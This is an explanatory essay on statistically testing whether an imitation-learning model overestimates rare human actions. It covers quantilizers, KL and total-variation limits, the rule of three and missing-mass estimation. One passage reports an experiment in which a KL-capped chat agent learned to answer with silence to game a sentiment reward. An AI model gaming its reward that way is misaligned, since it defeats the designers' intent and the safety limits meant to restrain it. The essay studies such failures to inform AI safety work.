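# Testing whether an imitator's rare-action probabilities match real human behavior

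## What does matching rare human actions mean?

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior, without a goal that a programmer has written down. A language model in its first stage of training is an imitator because it learns to predict the next piece of text that a person wrote. An imitator assigns a probability to every available action, and sampling from those probabilities produces behavior that resembles the human original. Anyone can check the probabilities of common actions by counting how often people take them. But the imitator also assigns probabilities to actions that people take once in a million or once in a billion decisions, which are too rare to check by counting.

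Suppose a company trains a model on the work of its system administrators. The administrators are the *demonstrator* and the model is the *imitator*. Each decision has a *context*, which is everything the administrator has seen when she chooses, including the support ticket, the commands she has typed so far, the time of day, and the email her manager sent that morning. The company logs n = 1,000,000 decisions, each a context plus the action that followed, and this log is the *record*. The probability that an administrator takes action a in context x is h(a|x), and the imitator's probability is m(a|x). The *tail* consists of actions too improbable to appear reliably in the record, which here means roughly anything rarer than one in a million.

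*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses the same set-up in a very general form. The human and the imitator are both policies, which are rules that give a probability for each next action based on the whole history so far. The paper's toy example is a travel agent who chooses a type of restaurant for each of her fussy clients. She varies her choices, goes by intuition, and could not write down the probabilities behind them. An auditor therefore can't get h by asking her and has to work from what she did.

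### Single actions, classes and contexts

The narrowest thing to match is the probability of a single action, such as one exact command. Mismatches at this level often don't matter. For example, an administrator can delete a directory with either "rm -rf" or "rm -fr", which do the same thing. If people nearly always type the first and the imitator uses each half the time, m is far above h for the second, but the difference doesn't affect what gets deleted.

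People usually care about an *action class*, which is a set of actions with one total probability. An example is deleting the only backup of a production database, by whatever command. Whether an action belongs to the class can depend on the history as well as the command. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of histories, and its example is the set of histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An auditor has to fix the class before looking at the data. Otherwise she can always build one from actions that happen to be missing from the record, and then claim that the imitator overestimates its probability.

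An imitator's rate for a class of actions can also match the human rate on average but be badly wrong in a given context. Suppose one decision in a thousand concerns a server due for retirement, and administrators always wipe the disk in those cases and never otherwise. Their overall rate of wiping is 10^-3. An imitator that wipes the disk in 90 percent of retirements and in one of every ten thousand other decisions has the same overall rate, to within 0.01 percent, but it sometimes wipes live servers, which no administrator does. Conditioning on the context exposes the error, though a situation that occurs only once may not have a well-defined human probability.

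### Measuring the gap

From here on, the harmful class is deleting the only backup, which never appears in the record of one million decisions. We assume that a human would do this with probability h = 10^-9 per decision, and the imitator with probability m = 10^-6. A real auditor could estimate m by studying the imitator, but she would not know h.

The *overestimation ratio* is m divided by h, which is 1,000 here. When people never take an action but the imitator might, the ratio is infinite and the action is called *spurious*.

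*Total variation distance*, written ε, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes:

ε = max over sets S of |h(S) − m(S)|

It limits the absolute error on every class at once, since the imitator's probability m(S) can never exceed the human probability h(S) by more than ε. For a class with a human probability of 10^-9, this limit is of little use unless ε is also around 10^-9.

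*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average of log ratios, and the average uses the first of the two distributions as its weights. The order therefore matters:

KL(human, imitator) = Σ h(a) ln[h(a)/m(a)]

KL(imitator, human) = Σ m(a) ln[m(a)/h(a)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Both versions are zero when the distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

The measures can rank the same errors very differently. The table treats each case as having two outcomes, the class or anything else. The first row shows an ordinary error, where the imitator restarts a service 31 percent of the time and people do so 30 percent of the time.

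| Human probability | Imitator's probability | Total variation | KL(human, imitator) | KL(imitator, human) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 1.03 |
| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 9.9 × 10^-7 | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | infinite | infinite |

Under total variation and KL(human, imitator), the restart error is serious and the backup error is negligible. Both measures are also nearly the same whether people take a class of actions once in a billion decisions or never. KL(imitator, human) does distinguish these cases, but it is still only a few millionths of a nat when the ratio is 1,000, because it weights the log ratio by the imitator's small probability. Either KL can therefore be small even when the ratio on a rare class is large.

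### Why the ratio matters

An agent that only samples from the imitator deletes the backup about once in a million decisions, which the company may be able to tolerate. The problem becomes more serious when someone uses the imitator as the safe baseline for an agent with its own goal.

The *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the clearest case. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, called the base, and a score for each action. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together hold a fraction f of the base probability, then samples from them in proportion to their base probability. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the idea, suggests using as the base the actions open to a person, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With that base, the quantilizer is a compromise between copying people and maximizing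 the score.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it is in the base distribution, where f is the total base probability of the actions it keeps. To make the probabilities of those actions sum to one, it divides each by f, so an action gets its base probability divided by f, or less if it is on the boundary, or zero if it is excluded. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the bound as a lemma. Summing over a class of actions gives the same bound for the class. The bound holds however wrong the score is. If people almost never cause a disaster, an agent with f = 0.01 causes one at most 100 times as often, which may still be very rare.

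All of this assumes that the base is the human distribution, which nobody has written down. The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the natural substitute, which is to train a generative model on human actions and use it as the base. Carey points out that the quantilizers in his experiments had only samples of the demonstrations to learn from. The bound that holds in practice is therefore m/f, rather than the h/f that the safety argument requires.

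In the running example, f is 0.01. If the score rewards free disk space, so that deleting the backup ranks near the top, the quantilizer may take the harmful class with probability up to 10^-6/0.01 = 10^-4 per decision. If it had used h, the limit would have been 10^-9/0.01 = 10^-7. Over another million decisions, the expected number of lost backups is up to 100, compared with up to 0.1 using h. The designer thought she was allowing 100 times the human rate but allowed 100,000 times, because the quantilizer's factor of 100 multiplies the imitator's factor of 1,000.

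Only overestimation causes this damage. When an imitator puts m below h, the quantilizer misses some useful rare actions, but the bound on harmful ones gets tighter. Cohen and colleagues use this asymmetry in the 2022 paper with the travel agent. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and uses the leftover probability for asking the demonstrator to choose. As long as the true demonstrator is among the models it keeps, the ratio for actions that the imitator chooses itself never exceeds one. According to the 2024 paper, how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation is still an open question.

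Cohen and colleagues prove that restraining the agent by total variation instead goes wrong even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted human. Under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the agent's objective gain probability. Moving one percent of probability onto deleting the backup counts the same toward the limit as moving it onto restarting a service, so the agent has no reason to prefer the familiar action. When the objective is flawed, the best-scoring actions are the ones the designer wanted to restrain.

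### What training controls

The standard training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the imitator to give the recorded actions as much probability as possible. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that this is the same as minimizing KL(record, imitator). If the record is large and the model generalizes well, KL(human, imitator) is also small. The same derivation splits the total divergence into one term per context, weighted by how often the context occurs, so a poor fit in a context that occurs once in a million decisions adds almost nothing to the total.

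This order of KL heavily penalizes an imitator for giving almost no probability to an action people take, because the log ratio becomes very large. For an action that people never take, h(a) is zero and so is its term in the sum. Aboulalaâ describes this as a "zero penalty", which is slightly too strong. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the imitator gives to spurious actions reduces the total left for real ones. *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling* (2026) isolates the resulting penalty as ln(1/q(S)), where q(S) is the model's total probability on the outcomes that can really occur. For an imitator that puts 10^-6 on spurious actions, the penalty is −ln(1 − 10^-6), or about one millionth of a nat. It depends only on the amount of misplaced probability, so it is the same whether the spurious action is deleting a backup or making a harmless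 typo.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argued that a model trained this way tends to cover all the behavior in the data but also adds behavior that nobody ever showed. Minimizing the reverse order produces a more cautious model that omits some of what people do. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data, both orders would lead to h itself, and the difference appears when the model falls short. Huszár thought the reverse order was the better ideal for producing natural-looking samples, but explained that nobody can train on it directly. The record gives probability zero to everything it does not contain, so KL(imitator, record) is infinite for any model that generalizes at all. The same problem arises when measuring the reverse order from a record.

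One might still hope that a small KL(human, imitator) would keep the reverse order in check. Proposition 1 of Cohen and colleagues disposes of that hope with two outcomes, "take the action" and "don't". The trusted human takes the action with probability 0. The imitator takes it with probability ε/2, where ε is now any small positive number (at most one) and no longer a distance. An agent built on the imitator copies it exactly. Then:

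- KL(agent, imitator) = 0, because the two are identical.
- KL(human, imitator) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε.
- KL(agent, human) contains the term (ε/2) ln[(ε/2)/0], which is infinite.

So the agent and the human can each be as close as you like to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the human. Setting ε to 2 × 10^-6 gives the last row of the table.

The infinity alone proves less than it seems to. Change the human probability from zero to 10^-9 and KL(agent, human) drops to six millionths of a nat, and in either case the agent takes the action once in a million decisions. What the counterexample does establish is that a good training result carries no guarantee about the ratio, and it is the ratio that an optimizing agent can exploit. (The main theorem of the same paper makes a stronger claim about situations with no precedent.)

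Cohen and colleagues also looked for the gap in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and capped KL(agent, base) over the whole conversation, with the language model Mixtral as the base. Under a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Under a cap of 10 nats, it used almost all of the allowance to move toward silence, with moderate success. A 10-nat cap lets the agent always do something that the base does in only one conversation in e^10, or about 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they guess that KL(agent, human) exceeds 10 even though KL(agent, base) does not. The guess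 seems reasonable, but it isn't based on a count of silent teachers.

### What a test can establish

Since h is unknown, we have to evaluate any claim about the ratio with a *statistical test*, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for when a record counts as evidence against a hypothesis. For example, restarting the mail server is a fairly common action. The imitator does it in 1 percent of decisions, and the hypothesis is that people do the same. An auditor plans to collect 1,000 fresh decisions. She expects about ten restarts and will reject the hypothesis if she sees 20 or more.

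If the hypothesis is true, she will still see 20 or more restarts about 0.3 percent of the time, which is the test's *false-alarm rate*. If people in fact restart the server in 3 percent of decisions, she will reject the hypothesis about 98 percent of the time, which is the test's *power* against a threefold difference. If the human rate is 1.5 percent, the power falls to about one in eight. Because power depends on the size of the difference, a failure to reject means little until one knows the power against the difference that matters. For the backups, that is the difference between a rate of 10^-6 and a rate of 10^-9, and the auditor's count is zero.

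## What does a record say about an action that never appears in it?

The auditor has a record of a million human decisions, none of which was to delete a backup. This puts an upper limit on how often people delete backups, though it doesn't prove that they never do. She can find the limit by calculating, for each possible rate, how likely it is that a million decisions would include no deletions.

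Suppose people delete the only backup with probability p per decision, independently each time. One decision passes without a deletion with probability 1 − p, so n decisions in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000,000 and p = 10^-5 that is about 0.00005, and a rate as high as 10^-5 is hard to believe. For p = 10^-6 it is 0.37, and an empty count would surprise nobody. The usual convention is to reject any rate that gives an empty count less than a 5 percent chance, so the limit is the solution of

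(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The auditor's 95 percent upper limit on h is therefore about three in a million.

The 95 percent describes the method. Whatever the true rate is, at most one record in twenty will give her a limit below it. This doesn't mean that h has a 95 percent probability of being under three in a million. That probability would depend on what she believed about h beforehand.

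Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming zero mortality for their operations. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of the 1983 examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule gives a limit of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, so the new agent could be 12 times as dangerous as the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, 167 patients would still have no reactions 78 percent of the time.

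When the action does occur, say k times, the upper limit is the largest p that gives k or fewer occurrences at least a 5 percent chance:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) ≥ 0.05

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n decisions contain the action. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for simulated failures of control systems. When k = 0, the bound reduces to the equation above. One occurrence raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and three raise it to about 7.8/n.

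### Detecting overestimation and ruling it out

From an empty count, the auditor can conclude that h is below 3/n. If the imitator's m is above 3/n, she has therefore shown that it overestimates the class, by a ratio of at least mn/3. With a million decisions, this works only if m exceeds about three in a million. The imitator deletes the backup at a rate of one in a million, so she can't show that it overestimates this action, even though its rate is 1,000 times the human rate. If people deleted backups at exactly the imitator's rate, she would still see an empty count 37 percent of the time.

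With three million decisions, she would almost certainly catch the error. If people delete a backup once in a billion decisions, she would again find no deletions (the chance is 99.7 percent), and the limit would fall to just under 10^-6. The length of record she needs depends on m and very little on h, so she doesn't need billions of decisions to expose a thousandfold error.

Certifying the imitator is much harder because she needs examples of people taking the action. To show that m is at most r times h, she must show that h is at least m/r, which requires a lower limit on the human rate. An empty count can't give her a lower limit above zero, however long the record is, because the probability of an empty count, (1 − p)^n, is highest at p = 0. With k examples, the lower limit is the smallest p that gives k or more occurrences at least a 5 percent chance.

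People do sometimes email a password in plain text. Suppose the imitator does this with probability 10^-5. The table shows what she could conclude from different counts in a million decisions. Each limit has its own 5 percent chance of being wrong.

| Human occurrences | Lower limit on h | Upper limit on h | Overestimation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 × 10^-6 | at least 3.3, no upper limit |
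| 1 | 5.1 × 10^-8 | 4.7 × 10^-6 | 2.1 to 195 |
| 3 | 8.2 × 10^-7 | 7.8 × 10^-6 | 1.3 to 12 |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10^-6 | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 0.59 to 1.8 |

A single human example lowers the largest possible ratio from infinity to 195, and ten examples lower it to below two. If people never take an action, the record will never contain an example, and more data can only raise the minimum ratio she has proved. For the backups, she should expect to wait about a billion decisions for the first human deletion. A perfect imitator, with m = 10^-9, would be just as hard to certify.

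The designer of a quantilizer can avoid this problem for any harm she can name, because the m/f limit doesn't involve h and a good measurement of m is enough. She needs the ratio between m and h when she relies on human restraint to cover harms she hasn't listed.

Using the upper limit 3/n in place of h may seem cautious, but it can understate the imitator's risk because h is the denominator of the ratio. For the backups, the ratio becomes 10^-6 divided by 3 × 10^-6, or one third, which makes the imitator look safer than the administrators. Winkler and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8 percent with the rule of three as the false-positive rate, and at 100 percent with a false-positive rate of zero. The supposedly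 conservative limit understated the danger because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder.

Winkler and colleagues propose using a *prior*, a distribution over the possible rates that reflects what one knows before seeing the data. For Smith's daughter, a prior based on expert advice put the chance of the disorder at 5.3 percent. For the contrast agent, they centered the prior on the old agent's rate, and the 95 percent limit dropped from 1.8 percent to 0.11 percent. They also found that priors meant to be neutral give very different results when the count is zero.

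The disagreement is worse for the lower limit that the auditor needs. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, her empty count gives a 95 percent lower limit of 5.1 × 10^-8, and she would certify that the ratio for backups is at most 20. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight near 0 and 1, she would certify a ratio of at most about 510. Both certificates are false, since the real ratio is 1,000. They rest on lower limits that came from the priors, with no support from the record.

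### How long the record would have to be

Suppose the company has 200 administrators who each log 20 decisions a day for 250 working days a year, for a total of a million decisions. The table gives the number of decisions she needs for three purposes. To show that the human rate is below p, she needs 3/p decisions without an occurrence. To have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one example when the rate is p, she needs about 2.3/p decisions. Bland's *Detecting a single event* calculates this by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.1. To measure the rate to within 20 percent, she needs about 96 occurrences, which takes about 96/p decisions.

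| Rate p | To show h is below p | Time needed for that | To see one example | To measure h within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 1 day | 2,300 | 96,000 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 11 days | 23,000 | 960,000 |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 4 months | 230,000 | 9.6 million |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 3 years | 2.3 million | 96 million |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 30 years | 23 million | 960 million |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 300 years | 230 million | 9.6 billion |
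| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 3,000 years | 2.3 billion | 96 billion |

The same arithmetic applies to safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10^10 hours between failures. An engineer testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too little evidence. If she stops the test there and allows a 5 percent chance of rejecting good software, she has a more than 50 percent chance of accepting software that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures reduces that risk to one or two percent, but takes 342 years on average with 10,000 copies.

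One popular way around this was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10^10 hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, so the true rate of joint failures could be 10^-7 per hour, and a century of testing would probably still show none. Knight and Leveson had run 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute a model of very rare failures but can't confirm one.

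They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is only 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them. An imitator can be such a case, since the auditor can sample from it much faster than any person works, though she can't speed up the administrators themselves.

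Death rates are better known for human drivers than for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, demonstrating it with 80 percent power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

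These figures treat the human rate as exactly known, which is a reasonable start when 32,719 people died in one year. The auditor of an imitator has the opposite problem, since she can study the machine at length but has no human deletions to count. Kalra and Paddock warn that even their human benchmark is uncertain and changes over time; in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. A company that tried to collect centuries of administrators' decisions would have this problem to a much greater degree, because the job would change long before the record was complete.

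### Many decisions by few people

These calculations treat the million decisions as independent, but the decisions came from 200 people with habits of their own. Suppose one administrator in a hundred secretly reads colleagues' email, and does so in one decision out of 50. The human rate is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-4, almost 70 times the limit these calculations give for a count of zero. Yet a random group of 200 administrators has a 13 percent chance of including no such person, in which case the count is zero. If the decisions were independent, the chance of a zero count at that rate would be about e^-200.

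For a habit like this one, the auditor effectively has 200 observations, one per person. By the rule of three, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3/200, or 1.5 percent, of the people who might hold the job are disposed to do it. (Bland gives 1.8 percent for 200 cases because he uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error at the upper end.) Another million decisions from the same people would barely lower this limit, but another 200 people would halve it.

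If she assumes nothing about how people differ, 1.5 percent is also the best limit she can put on h. In the worst case, 1.5 percent of people take the action at every decision and she hired none of them. This also makes overestimates harder to detect. An imitator that reads colleagues' email with probability 10^-5 is above 3/n, but she can't call that an overestimate without a reason to rule out a few habitual offenders outside her sample.

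How much this matters depends on the action. Anyone can delete a backup through a typing mistake on any day, so for slips the decisions may be close to independent. Deleting one in revenge depends much more on who works there. Shared circumstances can also link the decisions of different people. A faulty manual might lead the whole department into the same error, and records from a year without a faulty manual are little help in predicting a year with one. If the auditor defines the demonstrator as exactly these 200 people, she needn't worry about who is missing from the sample, but links between decisions still matter.

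### Classes chosen after looking

The rule of three also fails if the auditor didn't fix the class in advance. Suppose the imitator is perfect, and people and the imitator each take 1,000 classes of action at an average rate of three times per million decisions per class. Each class has a 5 percent chance of being absent from the record, so about 50 will be. If she picks out the absent classes and applies the rule to them, she will wrongly conclude that the imitator overestimates about 50 classes.

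The standard fix, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error among the tests. For K classes listed in advance, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05/K gives a limit of about ln(20K)/n. This is 9.9/n for 1,000 classes and 16.8/n for a million. Testing a million classes therefore takes only 5.6 times as much data as testing one to reach the same limit.

But K has to count every class she might have picked. If she can group a million distinct commands however she likes, there are 2^1,000,000 possible classes, and the limit from a million decisions is about 50 percent, which is useless.

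She can avoid counting the classes she considered by splitting the record. She looks for suspicious gaps in one half, picks a class, and tests it on the other half. Halving the data doubles the limit to 6/n, where n is still the size of the whole record. If she tests only one class, this limit is lower than the Bonferroni-corrected one whenever she had more than 20 classes to choose from. She should put different people in each half, because otherwise a habit missing from one half is likely to be missing from the other.

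She might, for example, carry over the class of all actions absent from the first half. The second half will almost certainly contain some of them, because people keep doing things that nobody has logged before. The rule of three therefore can't bound their total probability.

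## How much human behavior is missing from the record?

The *missing mass* is the total human probability of all actions that never occur in the record, or the probability that an administrator's next decision will be one that nobody has logged before. If U is the set of unseen actions, then

M = h(U) = Σ h(a), summed over every a in U

The auditor can estimate M without knowing h for any single action. For now, she pools all contexts and checks only whether anyone has taken the action before.

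### Counting the actions seen once

Suppose she removes one decision from the record and checks whether its action occurs among the other 999,999. The action is new to the remaining record only if it occurs exactly once in the full one. If she does this for every decision in turn, the share that turn out to be new is

G = (number of actions seen exactly once) / n

This is the *Good-Turing estimator*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace its properties to one identity. An action with probability h(a) occurs exactly once with probability n h(a)[1 − h(a)]^(n−1), so the average value of G is

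Σ h(a)[1 − h(a)]^(n−1)

Each term is also the probability that n − 1 decisions don't include *a* and the next one does. The sum is therefore the average missing mass of a record with n − 1 decisions. On average, G overestimates the full record's missing mass by at most 1/n, which is one in a million here.

If 20,000 actions occur exactly once in a million decisions, G is 0.02, and about one in 50 further decisions will be an action not yet seen. Wrongly applying the rule of three to the unseen actions would put their total probability below 3 × 10^-6, almost 7,000 times too low.

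The answer depends on what counts as the same action. If she counts commands with different file names as different actions, nearly every decision may be unique and G will be close to one. If she groups commands by their effect, G may be close to zero. She has to choose the grouping in advance and use the same one for the imitator.

The argument also assumes that decisions are independent. A command that one administrator types every morning is not a one-time action, but it would be missing from the record if the company hadn't hired her. The auditor can instead leave out one person at a time to estimate how often a new administrator would do something unprecedented. If 50,000 of the million decisions use commands that only one person typed, the estimate for a new administrator is 5 percent.

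### How accurate the estimate is

For independent decisions, the missing mass stays close to its average whatever the human distribution looks like. McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003 that the probability of exceeding the average by ε or more is at most e^(−nε²), where ε is now a margin of error. With a million decisions and a margin of 0.002, this is e^(−4), or 1.8 percent. The estimate G varies too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) bounds the difference between G and M by 3√(ln(4/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence this is 0.0063, so the auditor can put the missing mass between 1.4 and 2.6 percent.

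The typical error is smaller. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive the average squared error of G from the number of actions seen once and twice. Apart from terms that vanish faster than 1/n, it is the average value of

(1/n) [2 × (number seen twice)/n + G(1 − G)]

If 5,000 actions occur exactly twice, the square root of this is 0.00017, less than one percent of the estimate. For the least favorable distribution, it is about 0.0008. No other estimator could guarantee less than about 0.0005 for every distribution, so Good-Turing leaves little room for improvement by this measure.

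Even so, none of these margins is small enough to check the imitator's probability of deleting the only backup. A margin of 0.002 is 2,000 times that probability. To guarantee a typical error of 10^-6 for every distribution, she would need at least 250 billion decisions, or 250,000 years of the company's logs. She would still have only the total probability of all the actions missing from the record, and couldn't tell how much of it involves backups.

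### Why no estimator works for every distribution

An estimate of the missing mass with an additive error of 0.002 is tolerable when the true value is 2 percent, but useless when it is one in a million. A mass that small requires a small *relative* error, meaning the ratio of the estimate to the true value is close to one. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator achieves this for every distribution, however long the record.

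Their proof uses pairs of distributions that a record can't tell apart. Imagine two companies whose administrators behave identically except in one rare task, which has probability q at both. All rarer actions together also have probability q. There are two ways to do the task, A and B. At the first company, people choose A a quarter of the time and B the rest; at the second, the proportions are reversed. Suppose each company's record includes A, but neither B nor anything rarer. The missing mass is then

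- 3q/4 + q = 1.75q at the first company
- q/4 + q = 1.25q at the second

The two records can be identical, and then any estimator gives the same number for both companies. But no number is within one sixth of both 1.75q and 1.25q.

A longer record would probably include B and resolve the ambiguity for this task, but the construction has a similar task at every level of rarity, each half as probable as the one before, so the ambiguity moves to a rarer task. For any estimator, one can choose the proportions level by level to make it fail, which gives a single distribution on which it keeps failing at longer and longer records.

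The proof guarantees only a tiny failure, a relative error above 10^-4 with probability greater than 10^-4, though Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to improve those constants. The theorem rules out an estimator that eventually becomes as accurate as one likes, but it does not establish how large the error is in practice.

An estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of actions absent from the record, can be wrong by a large factor. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof of this by drawing the human distribution at random from a Dirichlet process. In one version, the first action gets a uniformly random share of the total probability, the second gets a uniformly random share of what is left, and so on. Given any record of n decisions from such a distribution, the missing mass has a 90 percent chance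 of lying between 0.05/n and 3/n, a sixtyfold range that nothing in the record can narrow.

### What heavy tails restore

In both constructions the probabilities fall roughly exponentially, so at any time only a few actions are rare enough to be missing from the record but common enough to matter. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a record has on average about 1.4 actions that appear exactly once, whether it contains a thousand decisions or a billion. An estimate based on so few actions can't be precise.

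When a distribution has a heavier tail, more actions appear exactly once in the sample. A distribution has *regularly varying* tails if the number of actions with probability at least x grows like x^(−α) as x approaches zero, for some α between 0 and 1. (The exact definition allows an extra factor that changes very slowly, such as a logarithm.) The standard example is a power law, in which the j-th most common action has probability proportional to j^(−1/α). Ohannessian and Dahleh showed in 2012 that, for these distributions, the relative error of Good-Turing shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

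Ayed and colleagues found that the relative error shrinks like n^(−α/2), again up to slowly varying factors, and that no estimator can do better for every power law. The rate makes sense because the number of one-time actions grows like n^α, and a count of N typically fluctuates by about √N. The table leaves out constant factors, so the errors it lists are rough.

| α | Relative error with a million decisions | Data needed to halve it |
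|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3% | 16 times as much |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 6 times as much |

The auditor doesn't need to know α to use the estimator. With 20,000 one-time actions, she has good reason to trust her 2 percent estimate as long as the decisions are independent. But she can't verify that the power law continues beyond the record. Regular variation is a claim about what happens as probabilities approach zero, and she can learn little from a million decisions about actions rarer than one in a million. The number of distinct commands might follow a power law for years and then level off because people have run out of useful commands.

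Assumptions other than heavy tails can also help. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the distribution is known to be exactly geometric, with each probability a fixed fraction of the one before, one can estimate that fraction from the common actions and use it to calculate the missing mass. But this method relies on common behavior to predict rare behavior, and whether that works for an imitator is what the auditor wants to test.

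### Testing the imitator's total

The auditor can now test the imitator's total probability on unseen actions, m(U). *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) calls this the *innovation rate*. To measure it, she samples actions from the imitator and counts how many are absent from the record. She should use fresh contexts from the same stream of work, because an imitator trained on the record may have memorized which action followed each recorded context.

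If 5 percent of the sampled actions are new, the imitator produces new actions too often. The human missing mass is at most 2.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the imitator overestimates the total probability of unseen actions by a factor of at least 1.9. If almost none are new, it has mostly learned to repeat the record. If 2.5 percent are new, the imitator would pass under the bound that covers every distribution. But its gap of half a percentage point from the human estimate is almost 30 times the typical error in this example, so she should suspect that the difference is real.

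An imitator can also pass this test even if all its new actions are wrong. Kalai and Vempala construct a model that spreads a total probability of G evenly over all unseen items. Suppose there are a trillion possible commands outside the record, and people would ever type ten million of them. An imitator built this way gives new commands the right total probability, 2 percent, but people would type only one in 100,000 of the new commands it produces. In a million decisions it would produce about 20,000 new commands, and most likely no one would ever type any of them.

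The total also doesn't show how likely the imitator is to delete the backups. An imitator could move 10^-6 of probability from new ways of restarting a server to deleting the only backup without changing m(U).

She can do somewhat better by splitting the unseen actions into kinds, since the leave-one-out argument works for each kind separately. If 300 of the 20,000 one-time actions delete something, the probability that the next decision is a deletion not yet in the record is about 3 × 10^-4, and she can compare this with the imitator's rate. But the count of one-time actions falls as she narrows the kind. For deletions of the only backup, the count is zero, so G is also zero and she has to use the rule of three again.

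### Why a well-trained imitator invents actions

Kalai and Vempala modeled why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Their model applies directly to actions if we replace facts with actions that people sometimes take, and hallucinations with spurious actions. In these terms, they show that under certain assumptions, an imitator with well-calibrated probabilities must produce spurious actions at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass.

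An imitator is *calibrated* if, among all actions to which it gives the same probability, the average human probability equals that number. This is weaker than matching h, since giving every possible action the same probability also satisfies it. The theorem assumes that the record consists of independent draws from a fixed source and contains no errors. Real actions must be sparse, with at most e^(−s) of them for every spurious one. The strongest assumption is *regularity*, which means that the record gives no clue about which unseen actions are real. Every unseen action is equally likely to be real and has the same expected probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

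m(spurious actions) ≥ G − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The miscalibration term is the total variation distance between m and the distribution obtained by averaging the human probabilities within groups of actions that have similar values of m.

A calibrated imitator puts about as much probability on unseen actions as people do. Under regularity, it cannot direct that probability to the real ones, and because those are scarce, nearly all of it goes to spurious actions. A perfect copy of h would be calibrated and never take a spurious action, but under these assumptions nobody could find it from the record except by luck.

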